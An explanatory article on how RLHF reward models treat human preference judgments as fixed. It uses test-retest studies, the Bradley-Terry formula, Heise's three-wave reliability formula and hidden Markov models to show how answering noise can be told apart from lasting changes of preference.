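# Estimating which human preferences are stable and which are still forming

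## What a preference model assumes about the person answering

Developers train AI assistants partly on human judgments. A person reads two replies to the same request and picks the better one. The developers use many thousands of these picks to fit a statistical model of what people like, then train the assistant to write replies that score well on it. This procedure treats each pick as the report of a preference that the person already holds and will keep. That assumption is often reasonable, but people also contradict themselves, change their minds, and answer questions on which they have no view. In the data, their picks look the same as those of someone with a firm opinion. An assistant that learns from the picks without distinguishing these cases may serve a wish the person has since dropped or never had.

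### From pairwise judgments to a trained assistant

Researchers call the procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number (the reward) for how well it did, and adjusts to get a higher reward next time. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write the rule that produces this number. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. They instead learned the reward from people. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games, and indicated which clip they preferred. A neural network learned to predict those choices, and its predictions served as the reward.

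Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3, at the time OpenAI's main language model. They worked in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine replies to the same prompt. Each ranking breaks down into pairs (nine replies give 36), and on these pairs the team trained a reward model, which takes in a prompt and a reply and puts out a single number for how much people would like that reply.
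3. The assistant wrote replies to fresh prompts, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning pushed the assistant toward higher scores. A penalty for straying too far from the starting model kept it from exploiting quirks in the scoring.

The last step uses the reward model in place of human judgment, so if the model is wrong about what the contractors wanted, the assistant is trained toward that mistake.

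Preference data also contains less information than it may seem to. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a textbook chapter on collecting such judgments, that the chosen reply is only better than the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong. Some interfaces let people rate how much better one reply is on a scale of five or eight steps, but developers commonly reduce the rating to a win or loss before training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that people make these judgments under instructions and time pressure, often on ambiguous material, which makes them different from the labels in a mathematical dataset.

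### The Bradley-Terry formula

To get from wins and losses to scores, most reward models use a rule that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each reply has a score, and the chance that a person picks reply A over reply B depends on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores and $e$ is about 2.718. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the gap is 1, and the formula gives A a 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73%, chance of being preferred. The chance is 50% with a gap of 0, 88% with a gap of 2, and 95% with a gap of 3. Because the chance depends only on the gap, a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other replies to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that adding ten points to the score of every reply to a prompt changes none of the probabilities.

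Training runs the formula backwards. For each recorded pick, the developers compute the probability that the current scores give to that pick, and take the negative logarithm as the loss. If the gap is 1 and the person picks A, the loss is 0.31; if the person picks B, it is 1.31. The training procedure adjusts the scores until the total loss over all picks is as low as it can get. For one pair considered by itself the result is simple. If a person picks A three times out of four, the best-fitting gap is the logarithm of 3 to 1, about 1.1. If the picks split evenly, the best-fitting gap is 0. (A real reward model is a neural network that scores millions of possible replies with shared parameters, so no pair stands quite alone, but the pull is the same.)

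The formula estimates the strength of a preference from how consistent the answers are. It assigns a large gap between A and B to someone who picks A 95% of the time, and a small gap to someone who picks it 55% of the time. Anything that makes the answers less consistent therefore lowers the estimated strength.

That reading is sound only if all of a person's answers come from one fixed preference. The assumption is easiest to see in the formula's older use, rating players from their game results. There, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes, the game is random while the player's ability is fixed. In RLHF the replies are the players and each human judgment is a game, so the judgments are random and the replies' scores are fixed. The formula also doesn't include dates, so a pick from January counts as much as one from June, and reordering the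 picks doesn't change the result.

Several researchers have objected to the assumptions preference models make about people. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, write that existing methods model people with "a single, static reward function". Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, traces this practice to control engineering, where the same action in the same state always earns the same reward. Lambert also mentions a smaller version of the problem, where a labeler's preferences can shift during a long session but training treats every label in it as independent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that the standard method assumes that the person has a preference at all and that the task captures it. They expect most people to hold a stable view and report it accurately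 when one reply is clearly better than the other, but they see problems with judgments about values or about situations that are new to the person.

### Five ways to give the same four answers

Suppose one person, Noor, asks an assistant how to tell a friend that she will not lend him money. Reply A is a plain refusal in two sentences. Reply B is longer, gives reasons and offers another kind of help. Once a month for four months, the assistant shows her the same two replies and asks which is better. She picks A in the first two months and B in the last two.

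The Bradley-Terry fit for this pair is a gap of 0, which means a 50% chance of either choice. But at least five states of mind could have produced the four answers. For each state, the table gives an invented true gap at each rating. A positive gap means Noor leans toward A.

| What lies behind the answers | True gap at the four ratings | What to do with the answers |
|---|---|---|
| A settled preference near indifference | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Average them |
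| A settled preference reported carelessly | 3, 3, 3, 3, with 40% of picks made at random | Average them, allowing for errors |
| Drift | 2, 2, −2, −2 | Replace the old ones |
| A forming preference | 0.5, 0.2, −0.4, −1, and still moving | Wait |
| No preference | There is none | Discard them |

**Near indifference.** Noor knows what she thinks of both replies and likes them about equally, so the fitted gap of 0 is correct. Her contradictions are answering noise, meaning variation in the answers while the underlying preference stays the same. More answers would only confirm the estimate. A weak preference can be entirely settled, so a small gap alone doesn't show that a preference is changing.

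**Careless reporting.** Noor firmly prefers the plain refusal, but she answers on her phone and four picks in ten are random taps. With a true gap of 3, she would choose A 95% of the time if she paid attention. The random taps lower that to 77%, and four such answers split two and two about 19% of the time. This too is answering noise, and averaging over more answers will show that she prefers A but not how strongly. The plain formula would give a gap of about 1.2 instead of 3, because it can only explain the stray Bs by a smaller gap. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming a 10% chance that the human answers at random, reasoning that people slip at some constant rate however obvious the choice is.

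**Drift.** In the first two months Noor wanted to be brief. Then she lost a friendship over a curt message, and since then she has wanted to be gentle. Each answer was accurate on the day she gave it. The average of the four doesn't describe her at any point in that period, so it is sensible to let the new answers replace the old, although two answers are weaker evidence than four. It also isn't always obvious that the newest preference should take priority. Carroll and colleagues describe a user, Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to forget that and order her some. Even if the assistant correctly estimates that Alice has changed, it still has to decide which request to follow.

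**A forming preference.** Noor has never had to refuse a friend before. Her first picks follow a slight leaning toward short refusals, which shifts as she thinks about it and tries a few real conversations. Her early answers never expressed a settled preference, so there is no old one to replace, and her latest answer is a poor guide too because she is still making up her mind. The developers should keep her answers, give them little weight for now and ask again later. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns that aligning a system to a snapshot of someone's preferences can misrepresent their longer-term commitments. That risk is greatest while a preference is still forming. An assistant trained on Noor's early leaning will also show her more short refusals, which may affect the preference she settles on.

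**No preference.** Noor does not care how anyone words such a message and taps something to get past the screen. Survey researchers call these answers non-attitudes. They may look random, or they may follow something irrelevant. If reply A was on the left in the first two months and on the right in the last two, she would produce A, A, B, B by always tapping the left-hand side. Collecting more of these answers would not help, and if the layout never varied, the model would confidently estimate a large gap between the replies where none exists. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that developers exclude such answers or give them less weight.

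Indifference and having no view produce the same fitted score, but they carry different information. If Noor is indifferent, the developers learn that either reply will suit her, whereas if she has no view, they learn nothing about her preferences, and other evidence would be a better basis for the reward model. The interface that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017 distinguished the two. A person could mark two clips as equally good, which went into the data as a half-and-half label, or as impossible to compare, which kept the pair out of the data. An interface that forces a choice between A and B doesn't record this distinction, and later analysis of that one answer can't recover it.

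Ghafouri and colleagues make a related point about models that treat choice as partly random, such as Bradley-Terry. They accept that when someone picks A in 75% of contexts, it can be reasonable to infer a weak preference for A and train on it. This inference suits a constructed preference, which a person forms when asked, using whatever considerations come to mind, because those considerations are real even if their weight varies. It fails when the person has no preference or when the answers depend on wording or position on the screen.

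Applying the wrong remedy causes new errors. If Noor is careless and the developers treat her as having drifted, they throw away two good answers and conclude from two stray taps that she now prefers B. If she has drifted and they treat the contradiction as noise, the assistant keeps offering a compromise she never wanted. Waiting for an indifferent person to make up her mind wastes questions, and discarding the answers of someone whose view is still forming removes the evidence of where it is heading. On moral judgments in particular, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues argue in *Moral Change or Noise?* that methods that treat preferences as static targets should ideally allow for legitimate changes in a person's moral reasoning.

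The order of the answers does provide some information. With the numbers in the table, drift produces the exact sequence A, A, B, B about 60% of the time, and indifference only about 6%. But this comparison overstates the evidence for drift, because the drift numbers were chosen to fit the sequence, as they could be for any sequence. Four answers are not enough to separate noise from drift, which takes more data and explicit methods.

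### Disagreement between people, inconsistency within one

Reward models usually pool answers from many people, which hides whether people disagree with one another or are each inconsistent. Suppose 100 people each compare A and B once, and 60 pick A. Perhaps those 60 firmly prefer A and the other 40 firmly prefer B, or perhaps all 100 are alike and each would pick A 60% of the time. In both cases, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the pooled answers gives A a score about 0.4 higher than B's.

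When people firmly disagree, there is a question of fairness about whose preference the assistant should follow. Using a single reward model settles that question even if nobody has considered it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the Bradley-Terry model as behaving, when labelers differ, like a hidden social welfare function, an unstated rule for combining many people's interests into one. If a person's own answers are inconsistent, the question is one of measurement, because that person may not have a preference to combine.

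One way to handle disagreement between users is to give each of them their own reward model. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with a weighted mix of shared scoring functions, where each user has one set of weights that can be fitted from a few comparisons. Noor's taste for gentleness is then no longer averaged with a stranger's taste for brevity. But her single set of weights is fitted with the same formula to all her answers together, so the assumption of one fixed preference now applies to each person instead of the whole group. The assumption may matter even more for an individual, because with only a few comparisons per person, a couple of careless or outdated picks can change the weights substantially.

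A person's preferences can contradict each other even if their answers stay the same for years. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) discusses preferences that run in a circle, A over B, B over C and C over A, which can happen when different qualities decide different comparisons. No set of scores can fit all three preferences. Two people can also each be consistent and disagree only because one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean comforting. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency checks cannot detect this difference in interpretation, and that the remedy is to ask a better question.

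Asking each of the 100 people again, though, would tell the two groups apart. Everyone would repeat their first answer in the group whose members firmly disagree with each other, but only 52% would in the group where each person picks A 60% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected from coin tosses.

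## How often people repeat their own judgments

Researchers measure how consistent people are by asking them the same questions again after a delay. This is a test-retest study, and the share of questions that a person answers the same way both times is the test-retest agreement. It shows how much evidence a single answer provides and limits how accurately any reward model can predict what people will choose, but it doesn't show why an answer changed.

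### Designing a retest

In a retest, someone who recognizes a question may just repeat the answer they remember, which makes the preference look more stable than it is. Researchers therefore mix the repeats in with new questions and don't mark them. In *RobotEQ 3.0*, Zhang, Che and colleagues (2026) asked ten people which actions they would want from a robot in 1,800 scenes, and showed each person 20 of the scenes a second time without telling them.

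Changing the layout between repeats also makes them harder to recognize, and it exposes people who always tap the same side of the screen, as Noor might when she has no view. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeatedly asked people which of two patients should get a kidney, randomly swapping the patients' positions and reordering the facts about them.

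The gap between sessions is harder to get right. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) describes retests of a questionnaire after one week, a common choice for limiting recall of earlier answers, and after two weeks, to limit it further. In *Error Span Annotation* (2024), a study of how people grade machine translations, the same annotators returned after two months. Longer gaps seem to lower agreement. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier experiments that compared gaps, one ranging from a few minutes to a few days and the other from a week to a month, and both found more inconsistency as the gap grew. Fading memory and real changes of mind would both produce that pattern, so a longer gap limits recall but also gives people more time to change their minds.

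### Measuring consistency

The simplest measure is **percent agreement**, the share of repeated questions that get the same answer both times. It can be high by chance alone. If someone approves 90% of replies at random in each session, without reading them, the two sets of answers will still match 82% of the time on average (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

**Chance-corrected agreement** subtracts these accidental matches. The usual version is Cohen's kappa:

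$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each answer occurs. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The person who approves 90% of replies blindly gets a kappa of about 0.

Correcting for chance agreement can make a large difference. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians marked AI systems' answers as correct or not. Pairs of physicians agreed on 80% to 89% of answers, depending on the system, but kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.56 to 0.66. The two measures differed most for two small models that rarely answered correctly. Two physicians who each marked 14% of answers correct at random would agree 76% of the time. The arithmetic is the same when one person judges the same answers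 twice.

The choice of measure matters when developers use it to weight participants. Zhang and colleagues weight each participant by their percent agreement on the repeated scenes, so that erratic participants count for less in the overall results. Participants selected 2.24 of the five available actions on average. Someone who ticked boxes at random at that rate would match themselves on about half of the individual decisions, and so would get about half the weight of a perfectly consistent person, whereas a weight based on kappa would be close to zero.

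When researchers repeat a question many times, they can also report the **dominant-answer share**, which is how often a person gave their most common answer. Someone who picks patient A in eight sessions out of ten has a share of 80%. This measure is biased upward because researchers decide which answer is dominant after seeing the results. The share can't fall below 50%, and chance alone will usually put it higher. Someone who answers by flipping a coin averages 75% over two repeats, 62% over ten and 59% over 20. The bias shrinks as preferences get firmer. Over ten repeats, someone with a true 60% leaning averages about 65%, while the bias is negligible for someone with a 90% leaning.

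### Ten sessions of kidney decisions

Boerstler and colleagues ran two studies on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of fictional patients, with facts such as how many years of life each would gain, and chose who in each pair should receive the only available kidney. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, once in Study One and twice in Study Two. There were up to ten sessions over two weeks. The team designed three of the six pairs to be easy and three to divide people. The results cover the 19 of 30 participants in Study One and the 52 of 82 in Study Two who answered at least half of the questions.

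Participants gave their dominant answer about 99% of the time on the uncontroversial pairs in both studies. On the three controversial pairs in Study Two, they did so 86% to 88% of the time. The figure for the equivalent pairs in Study One was 90% to 95%, but only one of those pairs really divided the participants. On controversial pairs, some people split their answers evenly, while others always gave the same one. Only five of the 52 participants in Study Two were fully consistent on all six pairs.

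Stray taps probably explain little of this inconsistency. In Study Two, participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it in under 2% of cases. The team also discarded any session with a failed attention check. People were less consistent when their other choices implied that they saw the two patients as nearly equal.

The results also help distinguish disagreement between people from inconsistency within one person. In the most evenly divided pair, one patient would live longer with the kidney and be able to work more hours, while the other had waited longer and had an elderly dependent. Participants chose the second patient 53% of the time overall. If each participant had been about equally likely to choose either patient each time, they would have given their own more common answer about 60% of the time on average. They gave it 86% of the time, so most of the division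 was between people who each clearly favored one patient.

Test-retest agreement is lower than these shares for the same behavior, so the two can't be compared directly. Someone who picks one patient 87% of the time gives matching answers on two occasions 77% of the time (0.87² + 0.13²). Agreement on the controversial pairs comes to roughly 80%, and kappa to about 0.6, after allowing for the spread between participants that Boerstler and colleagues report.

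Kappa is misleading for the uncontroversial pairs, though. More than 99% of all choices went to the same patient, so chance alone would produce over 98% agreement, and kappa is close to zero even though people almost never changed their answers. Psychologists define reliability as the share of variation that reflects real differences between people. When nearly everyone gives the same answer, the answers can be very stable and still have almost no reliability, so a low kappa alone is a poor reason to call someone's preference unsettled.

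Figures from other settings may well differ. The people who stayed for at least half of the questions may be more careful than those who left. None of them had a personal stake in the decision, and choosing who gets a kidney is very different from choosing between two chatbot replies.

### Retests of judgments about AI output

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) has the data closest to what reward models learn from. It tested whether people like replies that draw on an assistant's stored memories of them. Participants compared two replies to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal memories and one without. They could rate one reply as much better or slightly better, or rate the two as about the same. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

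Raters preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 repeats (68%). When they had first called a reply "much better", they chose the same side in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%). When they had called it "slightly better", they did so in 17 of 29 (58.6%). These counts ignore changes in strength, so moving from "A much better" to "A slightly better" counts as agreement, but moving to "about the same" does not.

Other recent retests use scores instead of choices. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, had professional translators score English-to-Japanese translations from 0 to 100. Most of the translations came from AI systems, and some were planted duplicates. Depending on the setup, a translator's two scores for the same text differed by 6 to 14 points on average, while scores from two different translators differed by 13 to 20. The translators saw all versions of a document over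 several screens and could go back to revise earlier scores, so memory may have made their repeat scores more consistent.

In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one annotator re-rated a set of images after six months. Agreement between the two rounds was 0.54 on weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, and most of the changes were to a neighboring score. The paper attributes small shifts in the overall ratings to randomness but suggests, based on individual cases, that the annotator had become more critical with experience. With only one annotator and two rounds, both explanations are possible.

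Some researchers see inconsistency as a sign of low effort. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) analyzes a scheme that has annotators label some samples twice and can tie their pay to how often the labels match. The paper assumes that a fully committed annotator will be highly consistent. The kidney results cast doubt on that assumption for close calls, where attentive people often reversed themselves. Paying for matches would penalize people who are nearly indifferent and reward anyone who kept notes on their earlier answers.

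AI judges used in place of people are also inconsistent. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), language models graded the same chatbot replies three times. Llama 3.1's chance-corrected agreement with itself was about 0.27 and DeepSeek-R1's was about 0.51, well below the 0.8 that researchers commonly ask for. Newer models may do better.

Abercrombie and colleagues searched the main archive of computational linguistics papers, which then held more than 80,000, and found only 56 that reported how well annotators agreed with themselves. Many of the other papers didn't need such a measure, but 56 is still very few. More than half of the 56 concerned machine translation. Fifteen didn't give enough information to work out how much time passed before annotators repeated the questions. In most of the rest, annotators repeated them within a single session, when people are most likely to remember their answers.

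Abercrombie and colleagues also ran a retest. Sixteen crowdworkers labeled 200 short texts, for example as offensive or not, and labeled them again two weeks later. They repeated 74.2% of their labels, only slightly more than the 66.7% on which two different people agreed. The team chose texts because earlier annotators had disagreed on them, so agreement on ordinary material is probably higher.

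The team hoped the two figures together would show why labels differ. Disagreement between people who were each consistent over time would suggest different perspectives, while disagreement between people who also contradicted themselves would suggest an ambiguous or difficult item. Two researchers then judged whether each item was subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their judgments did not match the agreement figures, and the researchers often disagreed with each other.

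### What agreement implies for a reward model

Developers usually test a reward model by counting how many unseen choices it predicts correctly. If people don't repeat their own choices, no model can predict all of them. To find the limit, suppose that for a given pair a person has a fixed probability $q$ of picking the reply they favor, where $q$ is at least one half, and that each answer is an independent draw. Two answers match if both go to the favored reply or both go to the other one. The agreement rate $a$ is therefore:

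$$a = q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

The best possible model always predicts the favored reply and is right with probability $q$. Solving for $q$ gives:

$$q = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

With 68% agreement, the square root is 0.6 and $q$ is 0.8, so no model can predict these choices with more than 80% accuracy, however much data it learns from. This cap is higher than the agreement rate because a retest compares two noisy answers, whereas a model's prediction can be free of noise.

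The 80% figure assumes that people are equally uncertain about every pair. If they are instead certain about 36% of pairs and choose at random on the other 64%, agreement is still 68%, because half of the random choices match. But a perfect model would then be right only 68% of the time. Any other mixture falls between these two cases, so an agreement rate gives a range for the best achievable accuracy, here 68% to 80%.

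| Test-retest agreement | Best accuracy if every pair is either certain or a coin toss | Best accuracy if all pairs are equally uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 58.6% ("slightly better") | 59% | 71% |
| 68.0% (all 75 repeats) | 68% | 80% |
| 73.9% ("much better") | 74% | 85% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports that its reward model predicted 72.8% of strong preferences correctly, and describes this as approaching the 73.9% retest agreement for strong preferences. But retest agreement is only the lowest value that the limit on prediction accuracy could take. The limit could be as high as 85%, which would leave the model 12 points short.

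The derivation also depends on the two answers being independent draws from an unchanging probability. If people remember their first answers, agreement rises and the calculated cap is too high. If their preferences change between sessions, agreement falls and the cap is too low for predicting what they would say on any one day. The option to answer "about the same" also affects the cap. Participants chose it for 18% of pairs in the study's main data. If they also chose it in 18% of the repeats, then about 83% of the remaining answers matched, and the cap for a forced choice between A and B would be about 91%.

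With a cap of 80%, a model could identify the favored reply in every pair and still score 80%, because the answers used to grade it contain the same noise. That score wouldn't mean the model is wrong about one preference in five. Researchers could reduce the noise by asking each person the same test question several times and grading the model against their most common answer.

The 75 repeats in the memory study are too few to estimate the agreement rate precisely. If they are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the rate is 57% to 77%, so the 80% cap could be anywhere from 68% to 87%. But they are not fully independent, because they come from only ten people, and one careless participant could noticeably lower the overall rate. If answers from the same person have a correlation of even 0.1, the interval for the agreement rate widens to about 53% to 80%.

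The difference between strong and slight preferences is even less certain, at 15 points with a 95% interval from −7 to 37. Stronger preferences are plausibly more repeatable, and the kidney results also suggest this, but this sample can't confirm it. The paper nevertheless cites the low consistency of "slightly better" answers as its reason for testing the model only on "much better" ones. Measuring agreement to within five points either way would take about 330 independent repeats, and more if many came from the same people.

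## Telling answering noise from lasting change

Noor's four answers were A, A, B, B. Suppose another user, Tom, compares the same two replies and answers A, B, A, B. Both picked each reply twice, so a Bradley-Terry model gives both a gap of 0. But Noor switched once and Tom switched three times. A single switch suggests someone changed their mind and kept to the new view, whereas frequent switching looks more like answering noise.

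The order of four answers is weak evidence of lasting change. If a preference is fixed and every answer is an independent draw, the six possible orders of two As and two Bs are equally likely. Two of the six, AABB and BBAA, contain a single switch. So a third of the people with a fixed preference who answer A twice and B twice will look as if they changed their minds.

### Why two rounds are not enough

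Answers from many people, or from one person across many comparisons, give better evidence, but two rounds still don't show whether answers changed because of noise or because preferences changed. In the retest of personalized ChatGPT replies, 68% of the repeated judgments matched. That could happen if nobody's preference changed and everyone picked their favored reply 80% of the time, or if everyone reported their preference perfectly and 32% of the preferences changed within three days.

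A third round can separate noise from lasting change, because changes accumulate over time and noise doesn't. If no preferences change, the first and third answers match as often as the first and second. If answers contain no noise and 32% of preferences change in each interval, the first and third answers match only when a preference never changed or changed twice, which happens in 56% of cases (0.68² + 0.32²). The table also includes a mixture of noise and change. It assumes that half of the preferences favor each reply and that changes in both directions are equally common.

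| What happens | Rounds 1 and 2 match | Rounds 2 and 3 match | Rounds 1 and 3 match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only: 20% of answers are slips | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Change only: 32% of preferences change in each interval | 68% | 68% | 56% |
| Both: 11% slips, and 20% change in each interval | 68% | 68% | 61% |

### Heise's formula

The sociologist David Heise turned this idea into a formula in 1969. He designed it for cases where many people rate the same thing on a scale three times. In his formula, each rating is the sum of a true view and a random error. The formula uses correlations, which range from −1 to 1 and measure how closely two sets of ratings go together.

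Write $\rho$ for the reliability of the ratings. Random error in both ratings shrinks the correlation between them by the factor $\rho$. Write $s_{12}$ for the correlation between people's true views in rounds 1 and 2, which is called the stability, and $s_{23}$ for the same thing in rounds 2 and 3. The three observed correlations are then:

$$r_{12} = \rho \, s_{12} \qquad r_{23} = \rho \, s_{23} \qquad r_{13} = \rho \, s_{12} \, s_{23}$$

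The reliability appears only once in the last equation, because only two ratings are involved however much time lies between them. The stabilities multiply, because change in the second interval comes on top of change in the first. Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third cancels both stabilities:

$$\rho = \frac{r_{12} \times r_{23}}{r_{13}}$$

Suppose the correlations are 0.64, 0.32 and 0.256. The reliability is then 0.64 × 0.32 / 0.256 = 0.8. Dividing the first two correlations by 0.8 gives stabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, so people's views changed much more in the second interval than in the first, while the amount of noise stayed the same. A researcher with only the first two rounds would have one equation, 0.64 = $\rho \, s_{12}$, and two unknowns. A reliability of 0.64 with no change would fit it, and so would perfect reliability with a stability of 0.64.

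Hout and Hastings (2012), in *Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items*, applied the formula to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. They used answers from 1,276 people interviewed in 2006, 2008 and 2010. Median reliability was 0.92 for facts about people's lives and 0.66 for attitudes. Beliefs and values had a median reliability of 0.71, but nearly every question about them had a stability above 0.80. Facts that cannot change, such as a person's birth month, had stabilities close to 1, as they should if the method works.

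Antoun and Cernat (2026) found a similar gap between facts and judgments in *Estimating Reliability in Cross-National Longitudinal Survey Measures*, which analyzed household surveys from seven countries with 341,506 respondents. Predicted reliability was about 0.94 for factual questions and 0.77 for people's assessments of their own health, work, finances and lives.

### When the formula breaks down

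Heise's formula assumes that reliability is the same in every round, that the errors in different rounds are unrelated, and that a person's next view depends only on their current view and not directly on earlier ones. Statisticians call the last condition the Markov assumption, and they call the whole setup, in which true views change step by step and are measured with error, a quasi-simplex model.

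*Assessing and relaxing assumptions in quasi-simplex models* (Cernat, Lugtig and colleagues, 2014) describes how each assumption can fail. Errors are related when people remember and repeat their earlier answers. Reliability rises when attitudes become clearer over time, as students' attitudes toward studying may at university. The Markov assumption fails when people return to an earlier position after a temporary disruption, such as a recession that reduces their working hours for a year.

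If memory added just 0.05 to each of the first two correlations in the example, the formula would give a reliability of 1.0 instead of 0.8, and all of the noise would look like lasting change. *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* (1999) found that even minor violations of the Markov assumption can badly bias the estimate, and that estimates can vary greatly from sample to sample, especially when stability is low. When stability is low, $r_{13}$ is small, and because the formula divides by $r_{13}$, a small error in it changes the result a lot.

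Hout and Hastings found an extreme case in a question about how much confidence people had in those running the executive branch of the federal government. Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush between the second and third interviews, and answers from 2006 had almost no correlation with answers from 2010. The formula gave a reliability of 10, which was easy to recognize as wrong because the highest possible value is 1. A bias that moves an estimate from 0.6 to 0.8 would go unnoticed.

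With four or more rounds, researchers can test some of the assumptions instead of relying on them. When Cernat and colleagues did this with five-round stretches of a British household survey, relaxing an assumption changed the conclusions in only four of 22 cases, so the standard model may often be adequate. Antoun and Cernat also used five rounds, but 49 of their 291 models initially failed to converge or gave impossible negative variances, most of them very small. A different estimation method resolved these cases.

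### The version for either-or choices

Preference data usually consists of choices between two replies, not ratings on a scale. The equivalent model for choices is a **latent Markov chain**, or hidden Markov model. At each round, a person is in one of two hidden states, favoring A or favoring B. They usually choose the reply they favor but sometimes slip, which is answering noise. Between rounds, they sometimes move to the other state, which is a change in the preference.

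In the simple case behind the table, Heise's formula still works. When half of the preferences favor each reply, the correlation between two rounds is twice the agreement rate minus 1. The mixed row has agreement rates of 68%, 68% and 60.8% before rounding, so the correlations are 0.36, 0.36 and 0.216. The formula gives a reliability of 0.6 and a stability of 0.6 in each interval. These convert back to the 11% slip rate and 20% change rate used to produce the row.

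The model also works when slips and moves are more common in one direction than the other. Gassiat, Cleynen and Robin (2013), in *Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable*, proved that three consecutive answers are enough to recover all the rates under three conditions. The share of people in each state must be the same at every round, people in the two states must answer differently, and the current state must provide some information about the next one. If preferences changed so fast that this month's didn't help predict next month's, the changes would be indistinguishable from noise. The proof doesn't determine which state is which, but we can reasonably assume that people report their preference correctly more often than not, which settles it.

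Some people may have no view and tap at random, which adds a third hidden state. Three rounds are then no longer enough under this theorem if the only possible answers are A and B. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (2008) shows more generally that, outside exceptional cases, 2r − 1 consecutive answers are enough for r hidden states, which means three rounds for two states and five for three.

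These theorems assume that the researcher knows exactly how often each sequence of answers occurs, which requires data from many people or many comparisons. They don't imply that three answers reveal one person's state of mind. At the mixed row's rates, Noor's sequence, AABB, would occur 5.8% of the time, compared with 2.6% if noise were the only cause. Her answers are therefore about twice as likely if some preferences change, which is far from decisive.

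### Settled dispositions and active updating

Heise's model assumes that each view a person holds develops from their previous one. Kiley and Vaisey (2020) tested that assumption in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* by comparing two accounts of how people answer the same question year after year.

In the **settled dispositions model**, each person has a fixed baseline. Recent news or a passing mood can push an answer away from it, but the effect is gone by the next interview. In the **active updating model**, a person starts from their previous answer and adjusts it in response to new experiences, and the adjustment carries over into later answers. In symbols, where $y_t$ is the answer in round $t$, $U$ is the baseline and $v_t$ is whatever is new in that round:

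$$\text{Settled: } y_t = U + v_t \qquad\qquad \text{Updating: } y_t = y_{t-1} + v_t$$

The two models differ in whether changes in a person's answers last, not in how much the answers vary. The settled model can therefore also fit people without firm opinions. The political scientist Philip Converse argued that many survey respondents have no view and answer more or less at random. Such people fit the settled model because their changes don't last.

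The two models make different predictions about the third answer. If dispositions are settled, the first two answers are equally informative, and the best guess is their average. If people update, the second answer is the best guess, and the first adds nothing. Kiley and Vaisey combined the predictions in one equation:

$$\text{expected } y_3 = \alpha + \beta \, [\varphi \, y_2 + (1 - \varphi) \, y_1]$$

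Here $\alpha$ is a constant, and $\beta$ measures how well the earlier answers predict the third, so it is 0 if people answer at random. The test depends on $\varphi$, the weight on the more recent answer. A value of 0.5 indicates settled dispositions, and a value closer to 1 indicates updating.

Kiley and Vaisey estimated this equation for 183 questions and scales from the General Social Survey, using three groups of people interviewed three times each between 2006 and 2014. For 75 of the 183, a model with $\varphi$ fixed at 0.5 was preferable, so there was no evidence of lasting change. Most estimates of $\varphi$ were between 0.5 and 0.6.

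For example, the survey asked whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of the 2,259 people who answered three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all of those changes were temporary, about half of the 257 should have given the new answer again in the third interview. In fact 147 did, about 18 more than expected. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that less than 1% of the sample showed evidence of lasting change, even though this question's $\varphi$ of 0.62 was in the top quarter.

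That count is probably too low. If everyone who really changed kept their new answer and the rest split evenly, it would take 37 real changes to produce the surplus of 18, because half of the 37 are already in the expected number. Slips and later changes of mind hide even more. In the mixed row of the earlier table, 20% of preferences change in each interval, but the same calculation finds a surplus of only 3.6%. Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge that measurement error pulls $\varphi$ toward 0.5 and that very frequent updating looks like noise. Still, $\varphi$ would be about 0.77 in the mixed row, and the much lower values for most survey questions suggest that lasting change was less common in those questions than in the mixed row.

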